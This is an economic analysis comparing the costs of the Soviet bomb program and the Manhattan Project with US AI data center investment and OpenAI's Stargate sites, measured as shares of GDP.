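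Prisoners, prisoners of war, deportees and other forced laborers made up more than half of the builders at first. Their rewards for meeting targets were extra food and shorter sentences, so the recorded cost of their work was presumably well below what free workers would have charged. Managers later replaced many of them with military construction troops, because the prisoners dug foundations well enough but did badly on anything complicated. The accounts also leave out the harm to people inside the plants. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of plutonium workers, half of them girls and young women, received very high doses of radiation.

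Foreign uranium distorts the figures in the same direction. Artemov estimates that Eastern Europe supplied 80 percent of the program's raw material, and many of the miners there were prisoners of war, deportees or people convicted of political offenses. An occupying power can pay far less for such ore than it costs to mine.

The bomb program's share also depends on how output is measured. Soviet statisticians used net material product, which left out most services and the wear on buildings and machines. It was smaller than GDP, so the same spending is a larger share of it. Price changes can easily outweigh that effect. Harrison's table puts Soviet defense spending in 1942 at 33 percent of net material product in the prices of the day, but at 61 percent of gross national product, a measure close to GDP, in 1937 prices. The first figure is much lower because food prices had soared while weapons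 had become cheaper to make. Since the share for the entire war effort can vary this much, an exact percentage for the bomb program would be false precision.

Most of these problems make the recorded cost too low. The true burden in the early 1950s was therefore more likely above the estimate than below it, unless investment took an unusually small share of Soviet output.

### What coming second saved

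Soon after the war, some Americans argued that another country could match the US plants for less than half the money, because it wouldn't have to rush or pay wartime prices and could choose a single bomb fuel, most likely plutonium.

The American accounts support this. In the Brookings breakdown of spending through 1945, the items that a plutonium bomb would have needed come to $701 million, or 37 percent of the total. These items are Hanford, Los Alamos, the pilot reactor laboratory at Oak Ridge, uranium and other special materials, research, and overhead. Some of the uranium went to the enrichment plants, so the true figure may be a little lower.

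Kurchatov made the same choice in 1943, after learning that the first American reactor had worked. The 1949 bomb used plutonium, and the enrichment plant in the Urals delivered its first usable enriched uranium only in November of that year. But the Soviet Union gave up the potential saving by setting out to build plants for plutonium, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, as the Americans had. The electromagnetic plant opened at the end of 1950, proved far less efficient than diffusion, and became a bomb factory.

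Artemov thinks the duplication was partly deliberate, because Beria's managers used rivalry to get results. Two large factories, in Gorky and Leningrad, competed to make diffusion machines. By 1952 they had designed more than forty types and put seventeen into production. Competition was probably a good way to get a working machine, but it wasn't cheap.

Espionage saved less money than its fame suggests. In PIR Center's *Интервью с А.К. Чернышевым* (2023), Chernyshev says the spies supplied the bomb's design, but Soviet engineers had to create the production technology and the plants. He works for the laboratory that built the Soviet bomb, so he has an interest in saying this. But American spending supports his point, since Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, took only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's money. Stolen bomb plans, unlike a copied AI model, can't be used without a reactor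 and a chemical plant to produce the plutonium.

The intelligence did give Soviet leaders the confidence to start building full-scale plants before they had reliable results from experimental ones. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wanted the Soviet Union to find its own route, arguing that a country following its rivals would never catch up with them. Beria, Kurchatov and others replied that this would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely, and Stalin agreed with them. Some of the information was public. Chernyshev notes that in 1946 a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the project, and sold them at five roubles each.

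Departing from the American model could be expensive. Harrison, drawing on work by the historian Nataliia Lebina, writes that an engineer named Voznesenskii persuaded the Urals enrichment plant to adopt a "patriotic" design for its uranium filters. After costly failures, the plant went back to the American design. Artemov says instead that Soviet specialists developed the plant's technology on their own and fixed it after Beria gave them three months and told them to start drying bread for prison. The accounts disagree about where the solution came from, but both describe an expensive plant that didn't work properly at first.

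### What coming second didn't save

The Soviet Union had almost no uranium, and stolen reports could not supply it. According to Chernyshev's figures, Soviet mines produced 2 tons in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. The first reactor built to make plutonium for bombs needed 150 tons, which would have taken more than twenty years to mine at the 1945 rate. Shamberg describes mines in the Pamir mountains with no roads or housing, where donkeys and sometimes camels carried out the ore.

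Germany supplied much of the missing uranium. A Soviet mission searching the country in 1945 found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had seized in Belgium. Chernyshev puts the total removed from Germany at 35 tons of metal and 300 tons of compounds, enough to yield 150 to 200 tons of metal. According to him, Kurchatov told Khariton that the first 100 tons had sped up the reactor by several years. If so, the captured uranium may have been worth as much as all the secrets. The Soviet Union paid very little for it, which is another reason to distrust a total in roubles.

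By 1949 the Soviet Union had found more ore, but about 73 percent of the natural uranium it had accumulated still came from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Chernyshev argues that starting earlier would hardly have produced the bomb sooner, because there was no uranium to put in a reactor. That seems right for the war years, though an earlier search for ore might have helped.

The Soviet program also had to make graphite. The first Soviet research reactor used 420 tons and the plutonium reactor more than 1,000 tons, all exceptionally pure. The Moscow factory given the job said at first that it couldn't reach the required purity.

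Trained people were also scarce. At the end of 1945 the main Soviet physics institutes employed just over 340 physicists, about 140 of them working on the atomic nucleus, and the country had around 100 radiochemists. The government set up special university faculties, which produced 760 graduates for the program in 1949 and 1,200 in 1950, and it brought in about 250 German specialists. The first plan called for a test in 1947. The test came two years late, which gives some idea of how much these shortages mattered in a program that could get nearly all the money it asked for.

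### Whether cost kept the bomb to a few states

According to the same early argument about imitation, cost would not stop any serious nation, since even two billion dollars was a small price for such a powerful weapon. The Soviet case supports this. The country had lost 27 million people and its western regions were in ruins, but it still paid for a bomb program and then an arsenal. It could do so because Stalin was willing to put the program ahead of everything else. The official instruction was to meet the program's needs regardless of the economy's other needs.

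Wartime Germany, whose physicists weren't far behind, is a partial exception. In *Analýza sovětského jaderného programu v letech 1942-1949*, a thesis on the Soviet program, Odložilíková (2025) notes that historians generally blame Germany's failure on the state of its economy and the war, which ruled out investment on the necessary scale. The German project involved only about 70 scientists. It lacked uranium, heavy water and factories safe from bombing, and the army needed resources at the same time. In peacetime, a country of Germany's size could have afforded a bomb program.

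When Winston Churchill returned to office in October 1951, he learned that the outgoing Labour government had spent close to £100 million on Britain's atomic program, with very little said in Parliament. That was roughly 0.7 percent of one year's British output, spread over about six years, for an average of little more than 0.1 percent a year. This share was well below the Manhattan Project's peak, though Britain was still rationing food. Britain also benefited from its scientists' wartime work at the American sites, which the spending figure doesn't include.

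The most expensive part of the American program, the uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, also turned out to be unnecessary for building a bomb. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, both with plutonium and both years before their gaseous diffusion plants opened. Artemov dates their success with diffusion to 1956 and 1967, and lists them as the only countries to repeat what the Soviets and Americans had done. His list leaves out China, whose first bomb, in 1964, used uranium from a diffusion plant that it had begun with Soviet help.

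Uranium enrichment then became much cheaper. In 1958 the Soviet Union began using centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas. According to Chernyshev, they used a tenth to a twentieth as much energy as gaseous diffusion and made enriched uranium at a fraction of the cost. Pakistan later used centrifuges too, with the help of designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought home from the Netherlands. The hard part for a country in Pakistan's position was getting the designs and specialized parts, which other governments tried to keep from it.

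Cost explains very little about which countries built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea have them, while Germany and Japan, with economies many times larger, don't. Canada had its own uranium, a working reactor by September 1945 and scientists who had taken part in the Allied project, but it decided not to make a bomb. Cost probably did limit how many weapons a poor country could build and how soon.

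## AI data center investment as a share of US output

Published estimates of AI investment in 2026 range from 0.8 percent of US GDP to more than 3 percent. The lowest estimate covers new data centers in the United States and the extra computers that companies have bought since the AI boom began. Higher estimates also include foreign data centers, ordinary computing, software, or construction that won't happen until the 2030s. Even the lowest estimate is almost twice the Manhattan Project's peak-year share.

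### Counting from official statistics

US statistics have no category for AI investment, so Epoch AI combines three figures. Data on construction spending for data centers come from a Census Bureau survey, and data on business purchases of computers come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Epoch AI estimates spending on networking equipment from market research.

The computer purchases include office laptops and printers, so Epoch AI counts only spending above the 2015–2022 trend, which gives the 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a page that collects the group's research, gives 1.4 percent for the same quarter, up from 0.7 percent. The larger figure includes ordinary computers, which account for the 0.6-percentage-point difference.

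Most of the 0.8 percent depends on the trend line, so an error in the trend would change the result. The economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) puts data center construction at about $42 billion a year in early 2026, which is 0.14 percent of GDP. Epoch AI puts the world market for data center Ethernet switches, the main networking item, at about $36 billion a year. The US share of that, 70 percent, is 0.08 percent of GDP, so even a large error in the networking estimate would hardly change the result.

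Some evidence suggests that the trend is about right. Since mid-2023, computer purchases have grown closely in step with imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and with the American revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of them. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same method and find that the trend looks similar whether it ends in 2021, 2022 or 2023. The method could still undercount AI investment if companies have put off buying laptops to pay for AI servers, because ordinary spending would then be below the trend.

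A more serious undercount arises because BEA's series covers only finished computers. As Brandsaas and colleagues point out, it leaves out equipment, such as servers, that companies assemble in-house from parts. According to Apricitas, imports of computers, parts and peripherals were running at nearly $400 billion a year, while business investment in computers was a little over $270 billion. Households bought some of those imports, but some were probably parts for servers that never appeared in the investment figures. The 0.8 percent is therefore more likely too low than too high.

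The share has almost certainly risen since the first quarter. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September. Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment, which includes computers, grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first estimate for the quarter. If everything in Epoch AI's count had grown at that rate for two quarters, the total would have risen from 1.4 percent of output to about 1.6 percent, and AI's part of it to about 1 percent of output. This extrapolation is rough because the growth rate is adjusted for inflation and covers a single quarter.

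### The Federal Reserve's count of projects

Brandsaas and colleagues also estimated the investment from the bottom up, using a commercial database of American construction projects. The database lists each data center's location, stage and total cost, which usually includes the equipment. Developers have historically abandoned about a third of the data centers they planned. The rest typically start construction about a year after the plan appears. The economists spread each project's cost evenly over its construction time, so a $12 billion project that takes two years adds $500 million a month.

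The economists ran many simulations of which projects would survive, using plans reported up to September 2025. On average, investment rose from $180 billion a year at the end of 2025 to $370 billion a year, or about 1.2 percent of GDP, in the second quarter of 2026. The midpoint, $275 billion, is about 0.9 percent of GDP, close to Epoch AI's 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The economists made their forecast before the official figures for that quarter existed, so the agreement is good evidence for both methods.

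Investment more than a year ahead depends on projects that developers have not yet planned. Investment in 2027 would be about $360 billion if they announce new projects at a quarter of the 2024–2025 pace, and $930 billion if they announce them at twice the 2024–2025 pace. If GDP grows 5 percent a year, that range is 1.1 to 2.8 percent of GDP.

### From a company total to a share

Shares based on company totals are larger. The five hyperscalers spent about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects that they will spend $800 billion or more in 2026. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts hyperscaler spending at 0.3 percent of GDP in 2019 and 1.4 percent in 2025. He reports that analysts expect roughly 3 percent in each year from 2027 to 2029.

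These totals are worldwide and include more than AI, so the calculation below subtracts spending outside the United States and spending unrelated to AI from the 2026 figure, then divides the result by US GDP. It assumes GDP of $32 trillion in 2026, roughly 2025 GDP plus 4 or 5 percent.

| Step | Amount left | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the five companies' worldwide spending | $800 billion | 2.5% |
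| Remove the 30 percent spent abroad | $560 billion | 1.8% |
| Remove $134 billion that has nothing to do with AI | $426 billion | 1.3% |

The 30 percent follows from Epoch AI's assumption about where the hyperscalers spend. The $134 billion is a guess, because the companies don't report AI spending separately. The guess is that without AI, their worldwide spending would still equal 0.6 percent of US GDP, as it did in 2023, with 70 percent of it in the United States. Some of the 2023 spending was already for AI. Using the 2019 share of 0.3 percent instead raises the final figure to 1.5 percent.

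The result is still well above Epoch AI's 0.8 percent. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI's figure covers January to March, and the companies' spending grew quickly through the year. The companies' accounts also include the servers they assemble themselves. However, the five-company total leaves out data centers that other firms own, including many that the hyperscalers lease.

### Adding software

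Apricitas puts total investment in data center construction, computers and software at more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5 percent of GDP. Software makes up over $750 billion of that. Construction and computers alone come to about 1 percent of GDP.

The software figure covers all business investment in software, including payroll systems and games unrelated to AI. Apricitas writes that an "increasingly large share" of it goes to training, deploying and integrating AI systems, but gives no number. Brandsaas and colleagues left software out because recent changes in it probably reflect other AI work as well as the running of data centers. That is a good reason to exclude it from a count of data centers, but a fair total for AI as a whole would include some of the $750 billion, because the salaries of people who write AI software are a real cost. Nobody can reliably say how much to include,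 so 3.5 percent is best treated as an upper limit on what American businesses were investing in AI at that time.

### The $10.3 trillion projection

The highest widely quoted figure, 3.63 percent of GDP, is Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 2025 to 2032. The estimate starts with the cost of a single campus that draws 200 megawatts. About a sixth of the power goes to cooling and other overheads, which leaves 167 megawatts for computers. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips uses about 142 kilowatts, so the campus holds about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other computing equipment brings that to $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and the power infrastructure $0.4 billion, bringing the total to $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

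He then applies the unit cost to a pipeline of projects. In his scenario, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), developers complete 182.8 gigawatts by the end of 2032 and another 117.2 gigawatts later, and they never complete 226.9 gigawatts.

Multiplying 183 gigawatts by $41 billion gives only $7.5 trillion. Rising prices explain part of the gap. In the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question* (October 2026), Van Nieuwerburgh said he assumes the cost per gigawatt will rise 4 percent a year. If developers built the same capacity every year, that increase would bring the total to about $8.6 trillion. Most of the remaining $1.7 trillion is presumably money spent by 2032 on projects that open later.

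Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is $1.29 trillion a year. If the economy grew about 4 percent a year in current dollars, GDP would average about $35.5 trillion over that period, and the annual spending would be 3.63 percent of it.

These choices affect the estimate substantially. In an earlier draft of the paper, from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied 200 gigawatts by the same $41 billion per gigawatt, with no price increases, and got $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP. By September he had lowered the capacity to 183 gigawatts, but the total had risen by a quarter because he included rising unit costs and spending on later projects. He also assumed slower GDP growth, which raised the share a little further.

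The next table changes one assumption at a time. The two GDP results are Van Nieuwerburgh's own, and the others scale his total in proportion.

| Assumption | Average share of GDP, 2025–2032 |
|---|---|
| Central case | 3.6% |
| GDP grows 5 percent a year in current dollars | 3.5% |
| AI raises real growth to 4 percent a year | about 3% |
| A gigawatt costs $36 billion | 3.2% |
| A gigawatt costs $60–80 billion | 5.3–7.1% |
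| Developers abandon a third of the pipeline | 4.3% |
| Developers build half as much as in the central case | 1.8% |

The alternative unit costs come from EMSNow's *AI dreams crash into stark $7 trln reality*. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein use $36 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says $60 billion to $80 billion. The abandonment rate of a third is the historical figure from the Federal Reserve economists. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that 43 percent of pipeline capacity is lost, which is more cautious than the historical rate. Schneider (2026) reports in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* that Van Nieuwerburgh calls his figure of 183 gigawatts conservative.

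The pace of construction is harder to believe than the abandonment rate. Schneider puts current US capacity at 57 gigawatts. Completing 183 gigawatts in eight years means adding 23 a year, or two-fifths of current capacity. At 850,000 homes per gigawatt, the new data centers would use as much electricity as 155 million households, more than the country has.

The Federal Reserve forecast also casts doubt on the $10.3 trillion figure. Even with the forecast's highest figure for 2027, investment over the first three years would total roughly $1.4 trillion. Reaching $10.3 trillion would then take about $1.8 trillion a year from 2028 to 2032, or nearly 5 percent of GDP. Some of this gap exists because the Federal Reserve economists leave out power infrastructure. But most of the $10.3 trillion would be spent in years for which few firm plans exist, so the figure is more useful as an estimate of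 what a very large plan would cost than as a forecast of what companies will spend.

### How many times the Manhattan Project

The multiples below divide each share by 0.42 percent, the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in 1944.

| Method | Period | Share of GDP | Multiple of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AI only | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 1.9 |
| Brandsaas and colleagues, forecast | Second quarter of 2026 | 1.2% | 2.8 |
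| Five hyperscalers, AI in the US only | 2026, projected | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI, all computing infrastructure | First quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| Hyperscalers, worldwide (Slok) | 2025 | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| Five hyperscalers, worldwide | 2026, projected | 2.5% | 6.0 |
| Apricitas, with all software | Around the end of 2025 | 3.5% | 8.3 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Average for 2025–2032, projected | 3.6% | 8.6 |

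Estimates limited to AI and to the United States suit this comparison best, and they put the buildout at about two to three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. These estimates are probably low because they cover only buildings and equipment. The Manhattan Project's plant alone took roughly 0.3 percent of GDP in 1944, and Epoch AI's figure is 2.6 times that.

### Why imported chips add little to GDP

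Imported servers raise investment without raising GDP, because the national accounts subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus adds $8.2 billion to investment. If all $5.6 billion of its computing equipment is imported, GDP rises by only $2.6 billion, because imports are subtracted from GDP. AI investment as a share of GDP includes the campus's full cost, but under that assumption less than a third of the cost is American output. The actual American portion is somewhat higher because American firms make some of the equipment. Apricitas reports that most of the imported computers and parts come from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia.

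AI investment's contribution to GDP growth depends on how much that investment changes from one period to the next. If it stayed at 3 percent of GDP for ten years, it would use a large share of resources each year but would not raise GDP growth above the growth rate of the rest of the economy. Slok projects that hyperscaler spending will rise from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2027. That would add about 0.85 percentage points a year to growth if all the money went to American producers, and almost nothing if it were all spent on imports.

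Recent figures are nearer the second case. In the third quarter of 2025, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent, AI investment minus imports contributed only 0.3 percentage points, according to Apricitas. The pattern was similar a year later. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to the change in GDP as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic work.

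The US economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all of that growth, but a very small contribution was enough to do so.

Data center investment may be reducing housing investment, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames data centers for crowding out home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right, since heavy borrowing for data centers helps raise interest rates.

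### Railroads, fiber and houses

Van Nieuwerburgh compares his projection with earlier American investment booms. His estimates for those booms changed between March and September, partly because he chose different years.

| Boom | Average yearly share of GDP, September paper | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | 0.7% | – |
| Railroads | 2.2% (1870–1890) | 2.4% (1865–1890) |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% (1905–1925) |
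| Interstate highways | 1.1% | 1.6% (1956–1973) |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| AI, 2025–2032, projected | 3.6% | 2.8% |

The estimate for electrification halved between two versions six months apart, so small differences between the booms mean little. AI ranks first and railroads second in both versions, but the railroad figure is what companies actually spent, while the AI figure is mostly a projection. By Epoch AI's measure, AI investment in early 2026 was a little over a third of the railroad average.

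The railroad figure also leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, as Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in the Brookings podcast. The omission matters more than he suggests, because chips are to a data center roughly what trains are to a track, and computing equipment makes up two-thirds of his AI total. Without that equipment, the projected average falls from 3.6 percent to about 1.2 percent of GDP, around half the figure for railroads. Adding trains to the railroad figure would be a better comparison than removing chips from the AI figure, since chips are the main AI expense, but he gives no estimate of what the trains cost.

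Railroads also took longer to build. Investment in them exceeded 4 percent of GDP in some years, and the yearly shares from 1870 to 1890 add up to about 47 percent of one year's output. Even if every gigawatt in the central case gets built, eight years of AI data center investment at 3.6 percent would add up to 29 percent, less than the railroad total.

Slok also compares AI investment with the telecom and housing booms. Housing was the largest of the three, with home building reaching 6.6 percent of GDP in 2005, more than twice the share he expects for the hyperscalers. He finds AI exceptional mainly for its speed. The hyperscalers' share rises by 0.85 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing and about 0.15 for telecom at their fastest. The Manhattan Project's share rose by 0.25 points between 1943 and 1944.

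In several ways, the railroad boom and the fiber boom of the 1990s resemble the AI buildout more than the Manhattan Project does. The Army owned the Manhattan Project and could decide to build K-25 and Hanford at once. No one could make such decisions for the railroad or fiber industries, and no one can for AI. Competing owners each build for the demand they hope to win, so together they can easily build too much. In Brown (2026), *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, Van Nieuwerburgh says he expects this to happen with AI: "Sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply."

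A data center can also earn money from customers as soon as it opens, as a railroad did from its first stretch of track. The Manhattan Project's plants had no income and needed no new construction money once they worked. Spending on the project fell by more than two-thirds between 1944 and 1946 because it had achieved its goal. Telecom investment, by contrast, collapsed after 2000 because there were fewer customers than investors had expected.

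A data center built to train one company's models can run another's or do ordinary cloud computing, whereas a gaseous diffusion plant is good only for enriching uranium. This makes private investors more willing to invest, since they can hope to recover some of their money if the original plan fails. That hope is weaker for AI than it was for railroads or fiber, because most of the spending goes to chips, which can become obsolete within a few years, while buildings and power lines last for decades.

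The railroad boom suggests that spending on this scale need not end up with the state. For two decades, railroad spending averaged more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP, and private companies did most of the building, with help from government land grants. Congress began to regulate railroads in 1887 because of the prices they charged, not because they needed more money than private investors could provide.

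## Stargate set against the Manhattan Project

Stargate is OpenAI's data center program, which the company and its partners announced in January 2025 as a $500 billion investment over four years. Spending at that rate would take almost exactly the same share of US GDP each year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. By late November 2026 the partners had nearly finished one campus, in Abilene, Texas, which cost about a tenth as much as the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP.

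### How the pledge changed

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), issued jointly with the Japanese investment company SoftBank, describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" and would start deploying $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by the Abu Dhabi government. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. They didn't say how much each would put in. President Trump hosted the launch at the White House, but the US government wasn't among the funders.

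The written announcement gave no capacity in gigawatts. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* restated the pledge as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* described it as a commitment to "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029 and gave no dollar figure. OpenAI said it had already passed that goal. It can only have meant sites and contracts, since Abilene was the only Stargate campus running and had two of its eight buildings in operation.

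OpenAI could build 10 gigawatts, the goal it now cites, and still spend well under the $500 billion it announced. The Abilene site will draw about 1.2 gigawatts and cost about $31 billion, or $26 billion a gigawatt. At that price, 10 gigawatts would cost $260 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion a gigawatt, they would cost $410 billion.

The new company did not end up building the data centers. Gardizy (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*, reported that the joint venture had no staff a year after the launch. OpenAI had signed separate deals with partners instead. The largest, with Oracle, covers 4.5 gigawatts and is worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to OpenAI (2025). That sum is apparently what OpenAI will pay for computing, so adding it to construction costs would count the same data centers twice.

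### Built, delayed and dropped

The planned capacities below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the seven US sites. The figures include power for cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September, the rest nearly complete |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Under construction, first computers due within weeks |
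| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction, first phase at least seven months late |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction, first building due in October |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Under construction, power supply still under discussion |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Mainly a server factory, in a town that has banned further data centers |

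Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements to estimate when each building on the campus began operating. Two were running by the end of 2025, four by late May 2026 and six by September. At that point they supplied 618 megawatts to the computers themselves, at a cost of $23.4 billion. The full campus will supply 824 megawatts and cost $31.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings opened around 1 November, assuming they would take as long as an earlier one, but on 20 November Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete." Epoch AI's estimates have been too early before. In April it thought four buildings were operating, then gave two of them later dates after Oracle said that only 200 megawatts were live.

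Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects a cost of $53.0 billion for the Shackelford campus, 20 kilometers from Abilene, and reports that none of it was operating in July. The campus will get its electricity from its own gas plant. Until November, VoltaGrid, the company behind the plant, had a permit for less than half the power the campus needs. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, reports that the state then approved 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 gigawatts.

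The New Mexico site is in the most trouble. According to Rao (2026), in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks*, officials have held up the permits it needs for power, and in September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice. Force majeure is a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Oracle wants to put off paying rent if the site misses its 2028 opening. Huxiu's *甲骨文巨型数据中心项目遭遇不可抗力* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg and the Financial Times, puts the project at 2.45 gigawatts and $165 billion. That is $67 billion a gigawatt, more than two and a half times Abilene's figure, so the two totals probably don't cover the same things.

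OpenAI has dropped a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but it has also added sites. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data*, describes a campus in Georgia. At a little over $9 billion a gigawatt, the Georgia figure appears to cover the buildings but not the chips. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, as large as the entire original goal, from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. These additions are still plans and could be dropped, as the Abilene expansion was.

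Abilene isn't the largest AI campus. Amazon began building one for OpenAI's rival Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its* puts New Carlisle above 1 gigawatt in March 2026, five times what Abilene had then. In November Epoch AI named Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Comparing Stargate with the Manhattan Project therefore covers only one of several AI efforts of similar size.

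### The arithmetic

Stargate's $500 billion pledge, spread evenly over four years, is $125 billion a year, or 0.41 percent of 2025 GDP (about $30.6 trillion). The Manhattan Project's spending in 1944 was 0.42 percent of GDP. Stargate's whole pledge is 1.6 percent of one year's GDP, compared with 0.96 percent for the Manhattan Project's whole cost, because Stargate was supposed to sustain for four years a rate that the Manhattan Project reached for only one.

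The even split is a simplification, because large construction programs usually start slowly. The Manhattan Project spent 43 percent of its money in 1944. If Stargate spent the same share in its biggest year, that year would cost about $214 billion, or 0.7 percent of 2025 GDP.

Nobody publishes accounts for Stargate as a whole, so its actual spending can only be estimated as a range. The low end is the cost of Abilene. A deliberately high estimate can start from the capital expenditure of Oracle, which owns the chips at most of the sites. According to The Next Web, Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. Wallstreetcn's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), an account of Oracle's September call with analysts, gives a forecast of $90–95 billion for the following year.

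Half of that second year had passed by the end of November, so Oracle had spent roughly $102 billion in eighteen months. Suppose that every dollar bought computing equipment for OpenAI. Equipment is about two-thirds of a campus's cost, and developers pay for most of the rest, so the total would be one and a half times as much:

$102 billion × 1.5 = $153 billion

The true figure is probably much lower, because Oracle has many other customers. In the three months to August it delivered more than 300,000 GPUs, of which 131,000 went to Abilene. The estimate leaves out SoftBank's two sites and anything Oracle spent before June 2025, but neither is likely to make up the difference. Spending the pledge at an even pace would have required about $229 billion by the end of November 2026.

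The next table uses 2025 GDP for the pledge and an assumed $32 trillion for 2026 in the two rows below it.

| What is counted | Cost | Share of one year's GDP | Share in the most expensive year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.19 billion (1940s dollars) | 0.96% | 0.42% |
| Stargate as pledged | $500 billion | 1.6% | 0.41%, if spread evenly |
| Stargate, high estimate to November 2026 | $153 billion | 0.5% | 0.35% |
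| Abilene, all eight buildings | $31.2 billion | 0.10% | 0.07% |

Abilene's share in its most expensive year is based on assigning each building's cost to the year it opened, though Oracle and the developer presumably paid for some of the 2026 buildings in 2025. Even on the high estimate, Stargate hasn't yet matched the Manhattan Project by either measure, though it still could. Oracle said in November that it had raised all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) links that statement to a $20 billion raise earlier that month. But the contract covers only Oracle's part of the plan, and Oracle doesn't expect its business as a whole to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year.

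### One customer, many owners

The Manhattan Project counts as a single program because one buyer paid for everything and one general could decide what to build next. Stargate has no single buyer and no one person with that authority. Its many sites don't disqualify it, since the Manhattan Project also had sites across the country and contractors ran much of the work.

Oracle owns the chips at five of the seven sites, and SoftBank planned to own them at the other two. Other firms own the buildings. Crusoe developed Abilene, Vantage is building in Shackelford County and Wisconsin, Stack Infrastructure in New Mexico, and Related Digital in Michigan. In Milam County the landlord is SB Energy, in which OpenAI and SoftBank agreed to invest $500 million each, according to OpenAI (2026). SB Energy also agreed to become a major customer of OpenAI, which makes OpenAI its investor, tenant and supplier.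 Epoch AI also lists Stargate sites planned outside the United States, which don't belong in a share of American investment.

Stargate's New Mexico site is funded by bonds, loans and equity from the investment firm Blue Owl, whose subsidiary Stack is the developer. Oracle will rent the buildings and sell the computing to OpenAI. Huxiu reports that if the power supply is late, Oracle must cover the lenders' interest and some of Blue Owl's return for up to three years, even while it withholds rent. The state land office has repeatedly refused a route for the gas pipeline, and neither OpenAI nor Oracle can overrule it. Private funding doesn't give them the kind of authority held by Groves, who had top wartime priority for scarce materials and a budget that Congress had agreed not to question.

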